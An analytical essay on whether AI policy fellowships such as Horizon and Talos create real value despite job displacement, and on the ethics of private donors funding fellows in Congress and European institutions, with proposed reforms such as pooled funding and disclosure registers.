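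J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* gives the results for nearly 30,000 job seekers after eight months. The last row follows from the first two.

| Comparison | Difference in share with long-term work |
|---|---|
| People with an offer, against neighbours without one | +2.5 points |
| Those neighbours, against people in areas with no programme | −2.1 points |
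| People with an offer, against people in areas with no programme | About +0.4 points |

In a town with 1,000 eligible graduates, half of whom get an offer, an ordinary trial would compare the two halves and find 12 or 13 extra jobs among those with an offer. Compared with graduates in towns with no programme, the 500 with an offer gain about two jobs and the other 500 lose ten or eleven. These figures are too uncertain to show that the programme destroyed jobs. The 2.1-point loss among graduates without an offer is significant only at the 10% level. Displacement would be expected to grow as agencies helped a larger share of an area, but Crépon and colleagues found no sign that it did, although they may have had too little data to detect it. They concluded that the net number of jobs created was negligible compared with the cost.

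Only 35% of people with an offer enrolled. If the rest lost 2.1 points, as their neighbours did, those who enrolled gained about five, so the help probably worked for them. According to J-PAL, however, the gap between people with and without an offer had closed after twelve months.

Displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. J-PAL reports that in extremely competitive job markets, people who weren't offered the programme were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have work than people in areas with no programme. Displacement also tended to be stronger where graduates competed mainly with other graduates.

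Studies in other countries have had similar results. *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance* (Gautier, Muller and colleagues, 2018) found that people left out of a Danish programme for the unemployed took longer to find jobs than workers in other regions. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2025) also found displacement, in a Swedish experiment with the same kind of double lottery. But Crépon and colleagues mention a study of a British scheme for unemployed young people that found no significant effect on those outside it, and an experiment in an online job market that found little displacement.

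### Does this apply to AI policy?

AI policy resembles the French job markets with the most displacement, since many well-educated people with similar CVs compete for a few posts. Successif has seen one opening attract over a thousand applicants. A programme that mainly improves cover letters and interview technique would probably do what the French caseworkers did, which was mostly to help some applicants get jobs that others would otherwise have taken.

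Most fellowships do more than help people get hired. The French agencies' workshops were much like those the public employment service already offered, and the programme did not try to make anyone a better engineer or accountant. A year in a Senate office might well make Ana better at policy work. The trial also counted only whether people had jobs, so hiring Ana instead of Ben would have counted as no gain even if she was far better at the job, and in AI policy how well somebody does the job is most of what matters.

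The number of jobs may also be less fixed. Crépon and colleagues explain displacement with a model in which employers don't create enough new posts to absorb the extra job seekers. A congressional office with a set budget fits that model well, but a think tank might not, because a donor who meets two excellent candidates can pay for a second post. If GovAI's US policy team grows as fast as planned, Ben has a good chance of a job there too.

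So it would be a mistake to apply the French ratio, in which displacement cancelled 84% of the apparent gain, to Talos's 70%. It would also be hard to run the same trial for AI policy, because the French trial needed 235 separate labour markets and most AI policy jobs are in Washington, Brussels and London.

### Where is the shortage?

If the think tank would have left the post empty without Ana, she has displaced nobody. How often that happens depends on which kinds of people employers can't find, and that differs between technical research and policy.

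In April 2026, a fieldbuilder (someone who works on recruiting and training people for the field) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on AI safety hiring. The fieldbuilder estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026. That number refers mainly to technical research, though critics of the programmes quote it as a sign of oversupply. For governance and policy, the fieldbuilder counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships and guessed that their graduates numbered in the mid-hundreds.

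| | Technical research | Governance and policy |
|---|---|---|
| People finishing fellowships in 2026 | 2,000 to 2,500 | Perhaps the mid-hundreds |
| Hardest people to find | Senior researchers who can mentor, research managers | People who know both the technology and policy, experienced political operators |

Both sides of the field also lack grantmakers, of whom there are only 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide, and senior operations staff, such as chiefs of staff. A think tank that has several junior analysts but can't find anyone to run its office will gain little from hiring another analyst.

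The policy column is the weaker one because it relies partly on unpublished data, and the fullest public account of what policy employers want dates from 2023. The reviewer had been in AI safety for only four months and was less sure about policy than about anything else in the review. At least a few policy fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, despite plenty of applications. That could mean good candidates are rare or selectors are too strict.

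MATS Research, part of the technical programme MATS, has more direct evidence from its late-2025 interviews with employers and funders, though few of the interviews concerned governance. In that field, interviewees said candidates lacked direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how regulators work, and couldn't learn this from reading. MATS Research recommends putting people into congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, and rates this far above policy projects done in isolation. That favours a Horizon placement over three months of writing a paper.

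### What the 2025 hiring survey ranked

For *Survey results* (2025), the careers adviser 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people running leading organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. They had trouble finding people who could be great chiefs of staff, had policy experience, spoke Mandarin, or were European citizens who understood AI. Two of these descriptions closely fit policy placements, since Talos strongly prefers EU citizens and a year in Congress is policy experience. The respondents apparently thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, so a single placement could be enough to make somebody employable.

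Talos Network tells donors that this survey ranked it the "#2 source of AI policy talent globally", but the published summary doesn't contain that ranking. The summary lists the programmes that respondents mentioned more than once as good steps for building skills: BlueDot's courses first, then Talos, MATS (technical), GovAI, ERA and Pivotal. The question covered AI safety as a whole, and the summary has no separate list for policy staff. Talos may have seen fuller results than those published.

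The ranking still reflects well on Talos, which trains people only for policy but came ahead of programmes that also serve technical employers. But 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many people named each programme, and with 38 respondents, two or three mentions could separate second place from fifth. The list also can't show whether employers would have struggled without Talos, because an employer may value its fellows highly and still have a runner-up for every post who is nearly as good.

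### Fifteen people the employer wasn't considering

80,000 Hours has come closest to reporting on displacement, using placements from its service that suggests candidates to hiring managers in AI safety and governance. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counts 15 cases so far in 2025 in which someone took a role that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". In each case, the employer hadn't been considering the person, and the person hadn't applied by any other route.

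This is better evidence than a placement rate because it is based on what the employer would have done. But it shows only that the employer would not have hired that person, and the job might have gone to someone who had applied in the normal way. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it is hard to establish what would have happened, and doesn't say whether it asked the hiring managers about their second choice.

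Other figures from the service suggest that employers often have another candidate they could hire. It ran 491 searches from 2023 to mid-2025 and learned of 24 placements on which its search had some effect, about one for every 20 searches. It helped to place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026, according to a recruitment notice coordinated by Lucia De Santis. Also according to the notice, roughly half of the people who got the jobs had never been in the service's database of more than 16,000 candidates, so employers were evidently finding many people without its help.

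### How a programme can help even if the job would have been filled

Adding a candidate helps most when there are few good ones. Suppose applicants' suitability is spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the employer always hires the best one. With *n* applicants, the best scores 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. A second applicant raises the expected score of the person hired from 50 to 67. An eleventh raises it from 90.9 to 91.7, and a 101st adds only about 0.01 points. Real employers make mistakes and some applicants are exceptional, so the benefit shrinks more slowly than this. But a programme that persuades an experienced official to become a chief of staff probably does more good than one that adds another graduate to 500 applicants for a research job.

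Programmes also screen candidates for employers. MATS Research found that employers put the most trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a strong reference from a colleague they know, and that fellowships are useful because somebody watches the fellow work for months. A host that has supervised Ana knows things about her that it would not have learned about Ben from an interview. The employer benefits even if the two turn out to be equally good, because it saves time and runs less risk of an expensive mistake.

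Screening also takes up the programme's time. Reading the 3,700 applications FAS received would take more than 300 hours at five minutes each. That time is well spent if several employers then rely on the result, but an employer that still reads a thousand applications of its own has saved little. Three months may also be too short to assess a candidate. Some of the employers MATS Research interviewed said that such fellowships often fail to distinguish people who can work independently from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. If screening were the main benefit, those trials would provide it for much less than a year's salary.

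A placement can add more by filling a job sooner than by filling it with a better candidate. If the think tank would have needed another six months to find Ben, he would have contributed only 40 points in the first year, so hiring Ana at once adds 60 points instead of 20. But a programme that gets its fellows hired faster doesn't necessarily fill vacancies faster. In the Swedish experiment, caseworkers passed on vacancies, which led job seekers to apply earlier for the most relevant ones, but Cheung and colleagues still found that other people lost out. To claim this benefit, a programme would need to know how long its alumni's jobs had been open and how long similar jobs usually stay open.

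A fellow who starts an organisation creates jobs instead of competing for one. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the technical safety organisation Apollo Research, has said that it would not exist without the technical programme MATS. One such case could outweigh a lot of displacement elsewhere. But a new organisation needs money and senior staff, and may take both from existing ones. A think tank in Brussels that loses its head of operations this way, for example, may not find another good one. The review of hiring found no solid evidence either way on whether AI safety has too few founders.

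### Asking the employer

Employers know things about displacement that alumni surveys can't reveal, so one suggestion for evaluating these programmes is a very short survey of hiring managers. As soon as they filled a job, managers would list the other finalists and say whether, without the person they chose, they would have hired the runner-up, advertised again or left the post empty. A programme could publish the share of each answer next to its transition rate.

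The answers would be imperfect, because a manager who has just chosen Ana is likely to think she was much better than Ben. Programmes would do better to collect ratings of both candidates made before the decision. Talos could begin with the employers of the 58 alumni it counts as successes, leaving out any jobs that Talos itself pays for. If 40 of those employers had a runner-up they would have been happy to hire, donors would learn more from that than from a more precise version of the 70% figure.

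## Is it proper for private donors to pay people who work on policy?

Some people would object to a private donor paying a fellow's salary even if the fellow did the job better than anyone else the office could have hired. The dispute became public in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings a few days later in a Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

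Some of the fellows worked close to the main decisions. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into how to regulate AI. His three chief allies on the subject were Martin Heinrich, who hosted Max Katz, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, which were both helping to develop AI rules.

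Politico documented where the fellows worked and whose money paid them. It also linked them to a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, and reported critics' fear that this would divert Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies. Any effect on legislation was inferred, and Lazzaro's summary mentions no bill, amendment or agency decision that a fellow changed.

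Lazzaro also wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding its influence "covertly". That is unfair about the first class, because Open Philanthropy had announced all 15 fellows in 2022 and the Good Ventures grant record listed the cost. Still, a voter reading an AI bill from one of these offices would have had to know to check the funder's website to learn this.

### Is there a conflict of interest?

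Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog POGO, accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress", where they might write the rules for their own field, and called this a conflict of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated his criticism in autumn 2025.

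Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, so "the AI industry" is a loose description of it, though it did have links to the industry. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had worked there as a contractor for a few months before helping to launch CSET. A grant doesn't normally give the donor a share of the profits. Stretton's charge would be much stronger if the people who supplied the money also owned shares in AI companies, because they could then gain or lose from what Congress decided.

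House ethics rules forbid a fellow to do work that benefits the sponsor, which is easy to apply when the sponsor is a drug company with a product to sell. A foundation that wants stricter safety tests for AI earns nothing when a bill requiring them passes, but by funding a fellow it may have gained more influence over the bill than other citizens have. The ethics rules barely address this kind of influence.

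Horizon replies that the host supervises and directs everything a fellow does. Zwetsloot also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon works independently of its donors and refuses money from anyone who seems to want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes.

These protections are sensible against a donor giving orders, but they work less well against influence that doesn't depend on orders. Suppose a senator asks a fellow who shares the donor's priorities for three ideas for an AI bill. The fellow suggests licensing advanced models, testing them for dangerous abilities and making companies report accidents, and leaves out privacy and discrimination. The senator makes the decision, but from a list that reflects the donor's priorities, even though the donor gave no instructions.

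### Do the fellows favour long-term risks?

Critics of Open Philanthropy's approach say its network focuses too much on what AI might do in future and too little on the harm it does now. How much this criticism applies to the fellows depends on whom the programme selects.

The pilot gives the critics some support, since Open Philanthropy particularly wanted applicants who shared its long-term focus. The Horizon Institute for Public Service now says that it doesn't screen for ideological alignment. It could still end up with like-minded fellows if it recruited mostly from like-minded communities, and it does advertise on the Effective Altruism Forum. But it also advertises through university careers services, which reach many students who have never heard of effective altruism.

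The evidence about the fellows' work and opinions is mixed. In the first year, one fellow helped run the health department's programme of free home COVID tests and masks, which is unrelated to the distant future of AI. Some fellows have published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI and oppose heavy regulation, according to the Washington Examiner. A few donors within effective altruism have complained that Horizon's fellows care too little about existential risk. Horizon could provide better evidence by surveying each cohort anonymously before the training and again after the placement.

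Dependence on a funder can also influence the programme itself. One critic on an effective altruism forum guessed that Open Philanthropy might stop funding Horizon if the programme became closely associated with the political right, for example through a prominent Republican alumnus, but not if it became closely associated with the left. The critic also thought Horizon would agree to almost any request from the funder about its public messaging. The critic gave no examples to support either guess. Another participant pointed out that Horizon deliberately places fellows with both parties, which would be odd if it were afraid of contact with Republicans.

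### Do AI companies benefit?

The third objection is that the long-term agenda suits AI companies, because a Congress busy with future dangers may leave today's products alone. Lazzaro describes the fellowships alongside corporate lobbying, as another way for Silicon Valley to influence officials from the inside.

Whether a company gains from regulation depends on the rule. A licence for advanced models would cost OpenAI money but could also protect it from smaller rivals that can't afford to comply. Much of the industry's own political money opposes regulation. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes $100 million political groups that campaigned against AI laws in 2025. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back one of these groups, Leading the Future. These donors evidently expect to lose from at least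 some AI laws, though their spending doesn't show which ones they fear most.

Zwetsloot says a fellow who has worked for a large AI company will not necessarily support it. In his experience, some former employees are quite critical because of what they saw there. That is believable, but a fellow who hopes to go back to the company in a year has a reason to be careful. Hosts could at least ask whether a fellow has kept shares in a former employer or has an offer to return.

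### Has a fellow changed a bill?

The closest thing to an example concerns the export of advanced chips. Many effective altruists support restricting sales to China, as do many national security hawks. The Washington Examiner found Horizon's profiles of two fellows who had worked on the subject. One had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, a data scientist, had worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, studying whether such controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. Both received offers to continue working in government.

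Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, also hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, his office and the office of Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren drafted letters raising concerns about NVIDIA's relationship with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. His office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

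The fellow could have written the bill, improved a few lines or had no part in it. Banks may also have already planned to work on chips and wanted a fellow for that reason. The bill would have affected AI companies differently, giving American chip buyers higher priority and NVIDIA less freedom to choose its customers.

The evidence of influence is clearer for a think tank, RAND. Its head, Jason Matheny, a former member of Horizon's advisory board, told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action. RAND has also hosted Horizon fellows, but it didn't need to place anyone in government to have this effect. Banning private money for congressional fellows would therefore still let donors influence policy by funding think tanks, which may be a stronger route.

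The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has also recruited fellows. This is good evidence that the programme is not a front for one party. It doesn't rebut the complaint about long-term risks, because a donor who cares about a single issue has good reason to want allies in both parties.

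A proper study could compare how offices' bills and hearings change after they host a fellow with changes over the same period at similar offices that never host one. The fellow's effect would still be hard to isolate in cases like Banks's, where the office may have been interested in the subject before the fellow arrived. The fairest comparison would be with offices that asked for a fellow and did not get one.

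### The attacks of 2026

In September 2026, the Trump administration made effective altruism a political target. Forlini (2026) describes the attacks in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the armed forces, and Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous".

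The administration wants to avoid AI regulation, which it fears would help China and unsettle the stock market. Forlini reports that opponents of regulation attack effective altruists to discredit wider concern about AI before it leads to laws. Effective altruism is easy to attack because 70% of respondents to a 2024 survey of the movement leaned left. But concern about AI extends well beyond the movement. In a Politico poll, 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

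The attacks could make it harder to place fellows in the executive branch, particularly at the Pentagon, which has hosted them before, but no published evidence shows that this has happened. In July 2026, two months before the attacks, the Horizon Institute for Public Service was still offering an executive branch track for its 2027 cohort and recruiting for its Rapid Response Fellowship. *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (fundsforNGOs, 2026) describes that fellowship as a year of full-time work in a federal office. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) reports that, according to the call, the government itself had identified a shortage of staff who understand AI and cybersecurity. These offers show only that Horizon expected agencies to take fellows at that time.

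An earlier case is even weaker evidence. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Before he had finished the paperwork, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes an official saying the department had decided to move in a different direction. The official did not mention effective altruism, and Burns was due to hold a senior government post, not a fellowship.

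The first good test will come in April and May 2027, when Horizon's next cohort looks for hosts. Even then, the overall matching rate could miss a problem, because if five fellows who wanted to join the Pentagon went to think tanks instead, Horizon would still have placed all of them. Anyone outside Horizon would notice the change only if it published the number of fellows at each type of host, and preferably their first choices.

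According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will then choose the committee chairs and most of the committee staff. New chairs with plans for AI laws may want technical help quickly, and a free fellow is an easy way to get it. Republicans might become warier of a programme linked to a movement that their own administration attacks. If both happened, most of Horizon's congressional fellows would soon work for Democrats, and Horizon would look partisan even if it had not changed how it selects fellows. It could try to place equal numbers of fellows with each party, as TechCongress does, but only if enough Republican offices still wanted them.

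### Why some European hosts are uneasy

In Europe, the funder's nationality is part of the problem. Talos Network says that government institutions and think tanks can be sensitive about who pays their outside fellows, and that legal or internal rules may stop them from taking people funded entirely by one American donor. It says its narrow funding is probably the main obstacle to new kinds of placement.

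The EU AI Office, for example, enforces rules on mostly American companies. A fellow there might see a company's confidential information or help decide how strictly to apply a rule. The office could reasonably worry about how it would look if an American donor paid the fellow's salary, even if the donor wanted strict enforcement.

Talos doesn't name any institution that has turned a fellow away or say which rules are responsible. It calls the evidence early and says the source of funding is not decisive for every job. Talos was also asking for donations when it made this argument. A short list of the placements it lost, with the hosts' reasons, would help donors judge how large the problem is.

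Talos wants €200,000 from other donors. Placements paid for with that money could satisfy a rule about who pays a particular salary. But the sum is only 8% of Talos's planned 2026 budget, and most of the rest would come from previous donors. Coefficient Giving would still help pay for choosing the fellows, training them and introducing them to hosts. An institution worried about American influence on the whole programme might not be very reassured. Talos hopes the first new donations will help it attract large European foundations, which would do more to reduce its dependence.

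### Could the public pay instead?

Congress could avoid most of these problems by hiring its own experts, as Representative Nathaniel Moran set out to do with his AI post. Members would choose the experts, taxpayers would pay them, and the rules for ordinary staff would apply. Zwetsloot himself wants government to have people who are "accountable to the American public".

The country could afford to pay them, but an individual office would find it harder. If each of the 535 voting members hired one expert at $130,000, the salary of a mid-level Horizon fellow in 2027, the total would be about $70 million a year before benefits. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly that much on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro. But unless Congress increased office budgets, a member would have to give up something else, such as an aide who helps constituents with their pensions,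 and many members would probably keep the aide.

Public pay also doesn't guarantee independence. A congressional expert may hope for a job at OpenAI, and a member of Congress can hire someone who will only confirm what the member already believes. Horizon's fellows could make the change to public pay harder if offices get used to free help. But some TechCongress fellows have become full-time congressional staff, so privately funded placements can also lead to publicly paid jobs.

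A revived Office of Technology Assessment would serve all members of Congress. The writer Max Moran argues that the old office gave Congress a source of information other than industry, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. A revived office could employ specialists whom no single member could afford. It would also publish its work, so outsiders could check it for bias more easily than they can check advice that a fellow gives a senator in private.

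But a report is a poor substitute for an aide. When two offices negotiate over the wording of a bill late at night, someone has to explain what a phrase would require a company to do. An assessment that takes a year may also be out of date before it appears. Congress already gets reports from GAO and the Congressional Research Service, so a new office would have to offer technical knowledge that they lack. A hostile majority could close it, as one closed the last such office.

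Public money doesn't prevent accusations of bias either. The Truman Scholarship, a federal programme for students who plan careers in public service, has faced complaints that it favours Democrats. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Truman Scholarship, a Democrat 'Talent Pipeline,' on Path to Reform* that a House committee is moving to change the programme. A federal AI fellowship could face similar scrutiny whenever a different party took power. Voters can at least replace the people who oversee a federal programme, which they can't do with a private foundation.

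### Pooled money and disclosure

If private fellowships continue, donors could pay into a common fund with an independent board. No single donor could then end the programme by leaving, and the board could refuse to tell fellows whose money paid for their placement. This would make it harder for a fellow to please the donor, or for a donor to take credit for a fellow.

Blind funding is difficult when one donor is much larger than the others. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million of the $30.1 million that Grantable records for 2022 to 2024. If Horizon had limited each donor to a quarter of its income, it would have needed about $35.5 million from everyone else to accept the whole gift, but it raised about $18.3 million from them. It could have accepted a smaller gift, but then it would have placed fewer fellows or built up smaller reserves.

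Pooling also works badly if the donors all want the same thing. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its many donors span the ideological spectrum. Some named donors are from outside effective altruism, such as the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, but it gave only $75,000. Most of the remaining money came through donor-advised funds, which can hide the original donors from the public, although Horizon may well know who they are. Under blind funding, by contrast, the programme is not supposed to know who its donors are, and an outside body should be able to check for conflicts.

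Disclosure would cost less than any of these reforms. Congress could publish a register of every fellow paid by an outside organisation, listing the host, the salary, the sponsor and the sponsor's largest donors. The Senate already requires supervisors to tell its ethics committee who pays a fellow. But a Horizon fellow's supervisor could correctly answer "Horizon", which would tell the committee little about where the money originally came from. To be useful, the register would have to include the original donors behind non-profits and donor-advised funds.

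Some donors would stop giving if they had to be named, including people with no wish to influence policy. A register could also hurt fellows. After the attacks of September 2026, a young engineer might reasonably fear that an entry linking her salary to effective altruism would keep her from getting a job at the Pentagon later, whatever she thought of the movement. Congress could reduce that risk by having the register list the sponsor, host and donors but not the fellow, though in a small office anyone who wanted to identify her probably still could.

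Disclosing who pays doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Think Digital Partners' *Meta funds 1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government* (2025) describes 12-month fellowships in the British government that were due to start in January 2026. The fellows would build public-sector tools with open-source AI models, which Meta has itself released. Meta's role was public from the start, but it still had an obvious commercial interest in officials getting used to such models. A grantmaker worried about AI risk has a less direct interest, although its fellows may work on the law itself.

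A stricter rule would bar fellows from any subject on which their sponsor's main donors want a particular policy. For Horizon's AI fellows, that could rule out most of the work they came to do. The House's narrower ban on work that benefits the sponsor is more practical, and Congress could strengthen it by requiring offices to record which AI bills a fellow worked on. Offices would resist publishing those records while a bill was under negotiation. They could release them a year later, which would be too late to affect the vote but would let people check whether a fellow like the one in Banks's office had helped write the bill.
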